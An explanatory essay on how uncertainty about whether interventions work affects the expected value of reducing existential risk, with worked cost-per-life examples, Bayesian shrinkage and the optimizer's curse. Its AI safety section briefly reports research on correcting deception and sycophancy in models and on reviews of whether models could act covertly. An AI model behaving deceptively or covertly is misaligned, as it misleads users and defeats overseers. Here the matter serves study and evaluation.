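# How uncertainty about what works affects the expected value of reducing existential risk

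## What is being estimated, and five ways to be unsure that it works

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and large asteroid impacts. Governments, foundations and private donors pay for work intended to reduce these risks, but they seldom know whether a particular project helps, does nothing or makes matters worse, because they can't observe what would have happened without it. This uncertainty should lower the estimated value of the work. The size of the reduction depends on the kind of uncertainty, because different kinds enter the calculation in different places.

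An intervention is a specific way of trying to reduce a risk, such as a research programme on airborne pathogens or a campaign for a treaty. A cause is the whole problem area, including every intervention that people could try, even those nobody has thought of yet. An intervention can fail completely while the cause remains worth funding, just as a failed drug trial does not show that a disease is incurable.

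The standard measure of an uncertain action's value is its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Health charities already rely on it. According to *Our Top Charities*, which the charity evaluator GiveWell updated in September 2025, a malaria net costs about $6, and saving a life with nets costs about $5,500. At those prices, roughly one net in 900 saves a life, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. Nobody knows which nets save the lives.

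### The basic formula

For an intervention against existential risk, the expected value per dollar is

(change in the probability of catastrophe × what is at stake) ÷ cost.

The change in probability is the intervention's efficacy, which may be zero or negative. The stakes are usually measured in lives or years of life, and their size depends heavily on whether one counts people who do not exist yet. Inverting the formula gives a cost per life saved.

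*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) discusses a much-cited cost-effectiveness estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion investment in biosecurity that removes 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. To get the cost per life-year saved, they divided the $250 billion by the product of that 1%, the expected number of catastrophes per century, and the life-years each would destroy. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland made a similar calculation that counted only people alive today. Removing 1% of a 3% risk to 8 billion people saves 2.4 million lives in expectation, at about $104,000 each.

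The 1% in that sum is a relative reduction, which takes the risk from 3% to 2.97%. An absolute reduction of one percentage point would take it to 2% and save 33 times as many lives. Writers on the subject do not always say which kind of reduction they mean.

Thorstad also warns that the value of reducing a risk depends on the period the probability covers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, given that 10^16 people could still live on Earth over the next billion years. This holds only if the cut applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million, while Toby Ord's estimate for the present century is about one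 in six. A claim to reduce the risk in a single century is easier to believe, but the reduction would be worth much less.

Multiplying averages is safe only when the factors vary independently. They do not if the stakes include future generations because, as Thorstad notes, a riskier future also has fewer people. Fixing the stakes at the number of people now alive avoids this problem.

### An example programme

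A hypothetical programme costs $10 million and, if it works, cuts the chance of human extinction this century by 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms. Counting only the 8 billion people now living, it would then save an expected 80,000 lives, at $125 each. The 80,000 is an average, because even a programme that works has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and otherwise changes nothing.

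Counting all 8 billion people alive today slightly overstates how much they would lose. As a commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* pointed out, they will grow old and die over the century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would kill fewer of them and take fewer years from each. The count also leaves out everyone not yet born, who make up most of what is at stake on many moral views.

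The phrase "if it works" now needs a probability of its own. Suppose that the programme either has its full effect or has none.

| Chance of working | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80,000 | $125 |
| 10% | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 2.5% | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 800 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | 80 | $125,000 |

To find the cost per life saved, one has to average the number of lives saved first and then divide the cost by that average. If the work has a 10% chance of succeeding, the cost per life is $125 in one case out of ten and infinite in the other nine, so averaging those costs gives an infinite figure, which is no use to a donor.

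If the best alternative saves a life for $5,000, the example programme does as much good per dollar when it has a 2.5% chance of working. This break-even chance is the programme's cost per life if it works, divided by the alternative's cost per life. Below 2.5%, the money does more good elsewhere. Ordinary doubt about success reduces the programme's expected value in proportion, but the value stays above zero as long as the programme has some chance of working. At a 1% chance it saves 800 lives in expectation, and at 0.1% it saves 80.

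The $5,000 is a round figure for the cost of saving a life in some of the best-documented ways. For grants from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell gives averages of $3,500 a life for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for nets. A cruder calculation gives a similar figure. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 metrics year and expects the programmes it supported to save 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 each. This somewhat overstates the cost, because the dollars include all grants but the lives come only from grants aimed mainly at reducing mortality.

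These prices are also uncertain. GiveWell (2021) calls its estimates "often highly uncertain" in a guide to its methods and rounds them up to the nearest $500. For two March 2024 grants for the same malaria medicine, the estimated cost of saving a life was about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. The price may also rise as donors use up the cheapest opportunities, as Reid (2026) concedes in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, which announces that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures will give $4.5 billion in all from 2026 through 2028. None of this changes the break-even chance much. It is 3.6% against an alternative that saves a life for $3,500 and 2.3% against one at $5,500, and it would be 1.25% if the price doubled to $10,000.

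The result depends much more on the assumed efficacy. Spending $10 million to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000 is the same rate as spending $100 million to reduce it by 1 in 10,000, which is the generous end of a funding threshold that Lifland used to arrive at $125 to $1,250 a life. Another commenter objected that a threshold is only what someone proposes to pay, and isn't evidence that any intervention is available at that price. The objection is right, and it also applies to the example programme, whose figure of $125 a life is an assumption.

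In a 2023 model for the research group Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy described twelve hypothetical $100 million projects and measured their success in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of risk removed per $1 billion. In the two most cautious cases, a success removes between 0.5 and 10 basis points per billion. The example programme removes 10 if it works, which is the optimistic end of that range. At its break-even chance of success, its expected cut is 0.25 basis points per billion. Duffy's results rank malaria nets between a project with an expected cut of 0.2 and one with 0.3. This suggests that the break-even figure is a sensible size, though the agreement is partly luck because Duffy counted the next few generations as well as the living.

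### Five kinds of doubt

The table covers the simplest doubt, that an intervention may do nothing. The money may pay for research that nobody uses, or for a safeguard that would have existed anyway. This doubt reduces the expected value to zero only if the intervention has no chance of working.

The estimate may also be noisy. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is itself an estimate, and the true effect of a successful programme could be far smaller. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate how often biological catastrophes happen. With every other input held fixed, the cost of their imagined investment ranged from 12.5 cents to $1,600 per life-year across the three. Errors can be large even where data are better. In 2011, GiveWell staff investigated a published cost-effectiveness figure in global health and found mistakes that had thrown it off by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell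 2017). If the example programme's effect were overstated by that much, it would cost $12,500 a life rather than $125. Noise reduces the expected effect to zero only if the estimate carries no information and one's prior, the probabilities held before seeing the estimate, already put the expected effect at zero.

An intervention may backfire and raise the risk it was meant to reduce. The expected harm is subtracted from the expected benefit, so a chance of backfiring can make the expected value zero or negative, which a low chance of success alone cannot do. If the example programme has a 10% chance of helping and an 8% chance of doing equally large harm, its expected value is the same as that of a 2% chance of helping with no risk of harm, which is below break-even. At a 10% chance of harm the expected value is zero, and at 12% it is negative, so the donor would do better to keep the money.

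The least certain projects in the Rethink Priorities model have an 80% chance of no effect, an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of harming, yet their expected value is still positive. Duffy acknowledges that this is because the model caps the size of a backfire at the size of a success and assumes every project is beneficial on average. The results therefore show that a high chance of failure is compatible with positive value, but they aren't evidence that real projects have positive value.

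A programme's benefit may also disappear before it is needed. A new technology can make a safeguard irrelevant before the danger arrives, and a later parliament can repeal a law. The programme's expected value would fall to zero only if the benefit were certain to disappear before the programme had prevented anything.

Finally, the evidence may not support any single probability. An assessor may be able to say only that the example programme's chance of working lies between 0.1% and 10%. Its cost per life then lies between $125,000 and $1,250, a range that includes the alternative's $5,000. This doubt reduces the programme's expected value to zero only if every defensible probability gives an expected value of zero. More often, there is no single cost per life to compare with $5,000.

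### Zero, too low, or impossible to rank

Critics who say that uncertainty destroys the case for an intervention may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

A value of zero means the $10 million buys nothing, so a donor should not fund the programme at any price. Any other use of the money that helps somebody is better.

Finding that a programme is worth less than the alternative is much milder than finding that it is worth nothing. At a 1% chance of working, the example programme saves 800 lives in expectation, while the alternative would save 2,000. The programme is still a good thing for someone to do, but it isn't the best use of this $10 million. The ranking would reverse if the programme cost less than $4 million or if the alternative cost more than $12,500 per life saved. Most arguments from low odds of success show at most that a programme is worth less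 than the alternative, even when they are worded as though they showed it is worth nothing.

It may also be impossible to rank the programme against an alternative. If every probability of success from 0.1% to 10% is admissible, the programme is always better than doing nothing, but it is better than the $5,000 alternative at some probabilities and worse at others. The programme and the alternative may then be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If the range also included serious chances of backfire, it would be unclear whether the programme is better than doing nothing.

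### Lacking the power and lacking the knowledge

A judgment about one programme does not extend to the whole cause of reducing existential risk, because cost-effectiveness varies too much between programmes. Thorstad quotes an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved, counting future people. He thinks such estimates greatly overstate the benefits, but even after a large correction, asteroid detection would still differ greatly in cost-effectiveness from a $250 billion biosecurity investment. A critic of the whole cause therefore needs an objection that applies to every intervention in it.

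*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) distinguishes two challenges to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions may affect the far future. Its working example is reducing existential risk. The control challenge is that nothing people can do would substantially improve the far future, even if they knew the objective chance of every consequence of every available action. The epistemic challenge is that some actions might substantially improve the far future, but people cannot tell them apart from actions that do nothing or do harm, so no available action substantially improves it in expectation, given the evidence they have.

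Extending the example to forty programmes, each costing $10 million, shows the difference. One would work, the other thirty-nine would do nothing, and no one can tell which one would work. Each has a 2.5% chance of being the right one, so a donor who picks at random pays $5,000 per expected life, while a donor who knew the right one would pay $125. If one of the thirty-nine would instead do as much harm as the right one does good, a random pick has an expected value of zero, even though the donor could fund an excellent programme if they knew which it was.

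Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge the more plausible of the two by far. Someone who knew all the objective chances could choose the best of every course of action open to an ordinary person. They could, for instance, write a book of precise instructions for the people and institutions that matter, containing new theorems and accurate predictions impressive enough to make those people follow it. It is hard to believe that such a person could find no way to improve the far future. This argument rebuts the claim that humans are simply powerless, but it does not show that any feasible amount of research would bring real donors close to that person's knowledge. The evidence on forecasting that Tarsney reviews is discouraging. Experts' political and economic predictions sometimes do little better than chance, accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and nobody has a body of forecasts reaching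 more than a century ahead to test. A programme valued only for its effects on living people avoids the worst of this problem because its benefit falls within the century, though someone still has to judge whether it will work.

Tarsney points out that general scepticism about whether anyone can deliberately change the world lowers the value of near-term charity as well as existential risk work, and so leaves the comparison between them unchanged. Specific doubts about efficacy, however, lower the estimated value of the example programme much more than that of its alternative. GiveWell rates the evidence for malaria nets as "exceptionally strong", based on many good studies, and no one can run such studies on extinction. Tarsney himself focuses on how long a difference lasts, which he examines with formal models, because benefits that fade can cut an estimate by many orders of magnitude.

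Tarsney adds that for someone choosing today among fixed options, it matters little which challenge is correct, since a programme with poor prospects is a poor choice under either. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for research first. Learning more would uncover nothing worth funding if the control challenge is correct, but it could be worth a great deal if the epistemic challenge is. A donor who found out which of the forty programmes works could save a life for $125 plus the cost of the research, instead of $5,000.

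## Estimating the chance that an intervention works

A donor who doesn't know which programmes work can still estimate the chance that each one does. The usual method is to list what has to be true for a programme to succeed, give each condition a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The donor then compares the result with the success rate of similar past efforts.

### Listing the conditions

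Suppose the example programme would develop a safeguard against engineered pandemics and persuade governments to require it. Four conditions have to hold.

| Condition | Probability, if the conditions above it hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and about as large as the programme assumes | 80% | 80% |
| The safeguard would reduce it | 50% | 40% |
| Governments adopt the safeguard | 50% | 20% |
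| They would not have adopted it, or something as good, anyway | 50% | 10% |

The programme then has a 10% chance of working, four times its break-even chance, and saves a life for $1,250 in expectation. The four probabilities are illustrative, and modest errors in them compound. Lowering each by 30% would reduce the programme's chance of working to 2.4%, just under break-even.

The danger condition is only that the risk is as large as the programme's designers believe. Multiplying by the chance of a pandemic as well would count that chance twice, because the programme's assumed effect of 1 in 100,000 already allows for the fact that a catastrophe probably won't happen.

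The programme may also succeed only partly. If it had a 10% chance of its full effect and another 10% chance of half that effect, its expected value would be the same as if it had a 15% chance of the full effect.

The donor can next check how often similar campaigns have worked. Suppose the donor finds 50 past campaigns for comparable safeguards, and two of them (4%) changed policy in a way that would not otherwise have happened. In the table, adoption and "not anyway" have a combined chance of 25%. Replacing that with 4% lowers the programme's chance of working to 1.6%, which is below break-even. The donor needs a reason to think this campaign is better than the other 50, and how far to move from 25% toward 4% depends on how noisy the original estimate was.

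### Linked conditions and missing routes

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose governments adopt half of the safeguards that work and a tenth of those that don't. If half of all safeguards work, governments adopt 30% overall. Using that 30% in the table would give a 6% chance of success instead of 10%, because it ignores that governments are more likely to adopt safeguards that work.

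The same mistake can also make a programme look better than it is. If governments are willing to adopt a safeguard, somebody else would probably have proposed it. A donor might overlook this and put the chance that the safeguard would not have happened anyway at 75%, because most proposed safeguards would probably not happen without their sponsor. If the right figure for safeguards that governments are willing to adopt is 50%, using 75% raises the product from 10% to 15%.

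Leaving out other routes to success makes the estimate too low. If governments refuse the safeguard, companies might still adopt it voluntarily. If the chance of that is 20%, the probability of adoption rises from 50% to 60%, and the programme's chance of working rises to 12%. A long list of conditions makes this error more likely, because each condition is another opportunity to assume wrongly that the plan fails if the condition isn't met. Twenty conditions at 90% each give a product of 12%, so a critic can make almost any plan look unlikely by dividing it into enough conditions. With a short list, a donor may well guess too high by overlooking the steps within a condition. For example, "governments adopt the safeguard" covers passing a law, paying for it and enforcing it.

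### How well people predict what works

All of these probabilities are judgments. Behavioural scientists have tested such judgments by running many interventions at once and comparing the results with predictions.

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) reports an experiment with 61,293 members of a US gym chain. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get them to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes produced a statistically significant rise in weekly visits, of between 9% and 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. The success rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as working, and 8% is the better starting estimate for a donor who wants lasting change. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would do best.

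In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), Milkman and colleagues sent 22 different text reminders about flu vaccination to Walmart pharmacy customers. The reminders raised vaccination by 2 percentage points on average, so the general idea was sound. But neither experts nor lay people predicted the most effective version, which told customers twice that a vaccine was waiting for them.

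Experts did better in a simpler setting. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how much effort online workers would put into a key-pressing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate. The forecasters had already seen the results of three other versions of the task, which probably helped. A donor would therefore do better to average many people's estimates than to look for the most eminent forecaster.

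Published trials overstate how well interventions work. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large US "nudge units", teams that test behavioural methods for governments. The average intervention raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of intervention. Selective publication alone would then inflate published effects by a factor of about 2.4. If the example programme's designers had overstated its effect by that much, the programme would cost about $3,000 per life at a 10% chance of success, still less than the $5,000 alternative. If they had overstated it by the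 full gap, a factor of about six, it would cost roughly $7,800 per life, more than the alternative.

None of these trials gives a success rate for work on existential risk. The gym programmes were small prompts to people who already had memberships, and the scientists could count visits within weeks, whereas nobody can count averted extinctions. A donor would learn almost nothing about whether the example programme had worked even from a century of survival, because humanity would very probably have survived without it too. If the risk without the programme was one in six, someone who began with a 10% belief that it had worked would end the century at about 10.0001%.

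The findings about judgment apply to existential risk better than the success rates do. If specialists can't pick the best of 54 gym programmes, there is little reason to expect them to do better with 54 ways to prevent a catastrophe, where nobody has ever corrected their guesses. Ineffective methods may also survive longer in a field without feedback, which would lower the true success rate. But parts of the chain do produce feedback. Engineers can test whether a safeguard works in a laboratory, and a donor can count how often campaigners win the laws they ask for.

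### Asteroids

The danger condition needs the least guesswork for asteroid detection, because past impacts give a rate. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay on how sceptical donors should be of high estimates, starts from a rate of one impact per hundred million years for asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, or a 1 in a million chance per century. The essay assumes that such an impact would kill everyone and that smaller ones would kill nobody. Searches costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact of that size.

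The essay estimates that the searches saved 10,000 lives at about $10,000 each, assuming a population of 10 billion. With 8 billion people, the figures are 8,000 lives and $12,500. That is more than twice what it costs to save a life with malaria nets, so even a successful programme against a well-measured hazard can be a worse use of money if only living people count. The essay makes up the difference by also counting humanity's future.

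Even this estimate assumes, without any measurement, that governments would have managed to deflect any asteroid the searches found. If they had only a 50% chance of doing so, the searches would have eliminated half of the century's asteroid risk instead of all of it, and the cost per life saved would double to $25,000.

We can also use the asteroid figures to check other claims. The example programme is supposed to remove ten times as much risk as large asteroids pose in a century, so it must address a much larger danger. We have no reliable estimates of how often the larger dangers occur.

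### Biosecurity, and a deliberately low estimate

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of extinction from engineered disease in three ways, because there was no known rate to use.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest figure from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Their lowest came from a study of laboratory accidents, which estimated a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that US research on dangerous pathogens would start a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an extinction risk of 1.6 to 80 in a million per century.

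The remaining estimate extends the statistical pattern of past attacks and wars, in which deadlier events are rarer by a steady ratio. If the pattern holds far beyond anything on record, about 1 in 70,000 biological or chemical attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack a year and one in ten of those extreme cases ends in extinction, the extinction risk is 1.4 in a million per year. The same method gives 0.5 in a million per year for war.

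Millett and Snyder-Beattie paid much less attention to efficacy. The World Bank had estimated that bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. The $250 billion in their analysis would fund a century of this protection. They assume it would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. This is a cautious guess that they never vary, so their wide range of results doesn't reflect uncertainty about how well the intervention works. If the true reduction were 0.01%, every cost in the range would be 100 times higher.

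They also argue that uncertainty about a very small risk shouldn't reassure us, because a mistaken estimate leaves more room for the risk to be larger than smaller. This is a good argument about risks, which can't fall below zero, but it doesn't extend to interventions, whose effects can be negative.

If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the investment would save a life for about $156,000 at the survey's 2% risk and for nearly $2 billion at the lowest estimate. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits, a year of life cost between $770 and $52,000 at the survey's estimates, which is below the $100,000 that rich countries commonly accept in health care. At the lower estimates, it cost between $110,000 and $16 million. They thought that much cheaper ways of reducing the extreme risks probably exist, and recommended more research before anyone spends large sums.

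Tarsney calculates what share of humanity's total effort $1 million can buy, without describing any particular intervention. He wants an estimate low enough that no sceptic would think it generous.

1. If humanity devoted all its time and resources to surviving the next thousand years, it could raise the chance of doing so by at least one percentage point.
2. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10^13 hours of labour, or 10^16 hours over the thousand years.
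3. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total.
4. Two trillionths of one percentage point is 2 × 10^-14.

Tarsney considers this far too pessimistic, for two reasons. The most useful work tends to come first, so a million dollars spent while few people work on the problem should do more than the average million. Work done now can also prevent catastrophes at any time in the next thousand years, while work done in 500 years can prevent only those in the second half of that period. He thinks these reasons could justify raising the figure by several orders of magnitude.

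As a check, he converts two other estimates to the same scale. The biosecurity figures imply between 6.4 × 10^-14 and 8 × 10^-10 per $1 million. Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point implies 10^-7. The table below multiplies all of these by ten to match the cost of the example programme.

| Estimate | Expected cut in extinction risk per $10 million | Cost per life, counting 8 billion people |
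|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's low figure | 2 × 10^-13 | $6.25 billion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest risk | 6.4 × 10^-13 | $1.95 billion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk | 8 × 10^-9 | $156,000 |
| Asteroid searches | 1 × 10^-7 | $12,500 |
| Example programme, 2.5% chance | 2.5 × 10^-7 | $5,000 |
| Example programme, 10% chance | 1 × 10^-6 | $1,250 |
| Todd | 1 × 10^-6 | $1,250 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of five million. They aren't strictly comparable, since Tarsney's figure covers a thousand years and most of the people it would benefit are not yet born. Tarsney warns against taking any of the numbers too seriously. The example programme at 10% matches Todd's estimate exactly, but both figures are assumptions.

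The low figure is also a less reliable lower bound than it looks. It assumes that a million dollars of effort helps on average, but a donor could still choose a useless or harmful project. The figure can be used to show that a typical effort need not have zero value, but whether a particular programme works has to be estimated separately.

### AI safety

AI safety research offers more to measure, because researchers can often test a training method within hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the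 model's scores on three to five tests, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, an agent spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model made by the AI company Anthropic. The corrected model scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

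The comparison with people gives a rough idea of how often a promising proposal works. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, since a method had to improve every test to score above zero. The best automated method beat the best human idea every time, but its score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and the humans had no chance to revise their work. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

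These results all measure success on a proxy. The study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training, and Chen and colleagues caution that the tests only approximate misbehaviour in real use. A donor should therefore estimate the chance that a method improves test scores separately from the chance that it makes a powerful future system safer. If the first is almost 100% but the second is only 30%, the remedy condition has a probability of about 30%. If 30% replaces 50% in the example, the programme's chance of working would be 6%.

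Success on measurable problems may be a poor guide to the rest of the field. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much safety research involves tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. Developers would then count a failed remedy as a success and wrongly believe their system was safe.

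When nobody can test a proposal, donors usually ask experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to 50%.

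The human results matter more for estimating efficacy. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Discussing them and dropping the judgments they felt less sure of raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores. A donor who asks one expert which of two ordinary proposals is better may therefore learn little more than that expert's opinion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered view, so longer study might produce more agreement. Agreement would not show that the experts were right, though, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

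A low level of risk is also weak evidence that safeguards work, since the risk may be low for other reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their developers did not intend. The first of the argument's eight parts is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their assessment is an informed judgment from a brief review that relied entirely on Anthropic's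 own internal report.

If they are right, most of the present safety would exist without the safeguards, so a donor can't count it as evidence that the safeguards work. That safety may not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. As models become more capable, safety will depend more on the safeguards, and their record so far shows little about whether they can keep such models safe.

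## Correcting a noisy estimate

A donor should lower an estimate of how much good a programme does when the estimate is both imprecise and unusually high. This applies even if the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many attempts. Some high estimates belong to very good programmes, and others belong to ordinary programmes whose estimates happen to be too high. When very good programmes are rare and errors are large, most high estimates belong to ordinary programmes.

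Online ratings have the same problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars probably isn't better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes how the website BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. Three 5-star reviews then give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

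Bayesian adjustment applies the same idea to any estimate, by pulling it toward the prior:

adjusted value = prior average + weight × (estimate − prior average)

weight = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (typical error)²]

The spread and the typical error are both standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. The weight is close to 1 when programmes differ greatly and the estimate is accurate, so the estimate hardly moves, but it is close to 0 when programmes are similar and the estimate is rough. Estimates below the prior average move up by the same rule.

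For the example programme, the donor can combine the 25% chance of policy change from their own analysis with the 4% success rate of past campaigns. If the analysis should get a weight of one half, the adjusted chance is 14.5%, which gives the programme a 5.8% overall chance of working and a cost of about $2,200 per life saved. With a weight of one tenth, the overall chance is 2.4%, just below break-even. The programme beats the $5,000 alternative as long as the analysis should get a weight of at least 11%, so the donor needs only a modest ability to tell good campaigns from bad ones.

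### The optimizer's curse

Comparing many programmes makes the error worse, because the donor picks the one with the highest estimate, which is also the estimate most likely to contain a large upward error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.

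The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler replaced some of their simulated figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), but this pattern remained.

Errors that vary in size across options do more harm, because they can change which option ranks first. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among interventions whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. When every estimate had an error of 50 lives, the estimate for the top-ranked intervention was typically about 25% too high. Titotal then mixed well-grounded interventions with speculative ones that were just as good on average but had errors four times as large. The donor picked a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong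 choice. Ignoring the speculative ones would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

A donor who ranks existential risk programmes against malaria nets by raw estimates is in much the same position. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* raised this worry about AI safety research and cash transfers, citing a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu. They found that if reliability varies enough between options, the top-ranked one can predictably be the wrong choice.

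The remedy is to adjust every estimate before ranking the options. If all the errors are equally large and the same prior applies to every option, the order stays the same and only the donor's expectations fall. Otherwise the order may change. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3 falls to 1, while an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1 falls to 2.

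To make the adjustment, the donor needs to know how much the true values vary. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis, the method Smith and Winkler used, can infer this from a whole group of estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar paper published a year later that used the same method. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and their known error is 4, the true values must have a standard deviation of 3, because the squares add up (9 + 16 = 25). Each estimate then gets a weight of 9/25, or 36%.

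This works well for trials, whose sample sizes show roughly how large the random errors are, but badly for existential risk, where nobody has measured the results of any group of programmes and the donor has to guess both numbers. Even in global health, GiveWell doesn't apply a formal correction for the curse. *The best cause will disappoint you* reports that GiveWell relies on trial evidence and on specific discounts, such as multiplying its estimates for deworming by 0.13 in case the original findings don't hold up.

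### How a rough claim can shrink toward zero

In 2011, Karnofsky argued for more than a discount. He was replying to people who held that charities working against extinction must be the best to support, since the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough. Such people often suppose that their calculation is 99.99% likely to be worthless, and find that the remaining 0.01% chance still outweighs everything else. Karnofsky thought even this allowed far too little for error, and Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him.

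In the model, the true values of the things a donor could do follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The donor has an estimate X, whose error also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of s. Before seeing the estimate, the donor gives a true value v a probability proportional to exp(−v²/2). If the true value is v, the chance of getting the estimate X is proportional to exp(−(X − v)²/2s²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its average, lies where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

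−v + (X − v)/s² = 0, which gives v = X/(1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 falls to 5 if its error is 1, to 1 if its error is 3, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10.

The next step is to let the error grow with the claim. Karnofsky considered estimates so rough that the right answer "could easily be 0 or 2X", and set s equal to X. The adjusted value becomes

X/(X² + 1),

which is slightly less than 1/X when X is large. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5 after adjustment, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, raising the claim lowers its value, and the value tends to zero as the claim grows without limit. No fixed allowance for error has this effect, since 0.01% of X keeps growing along with X.

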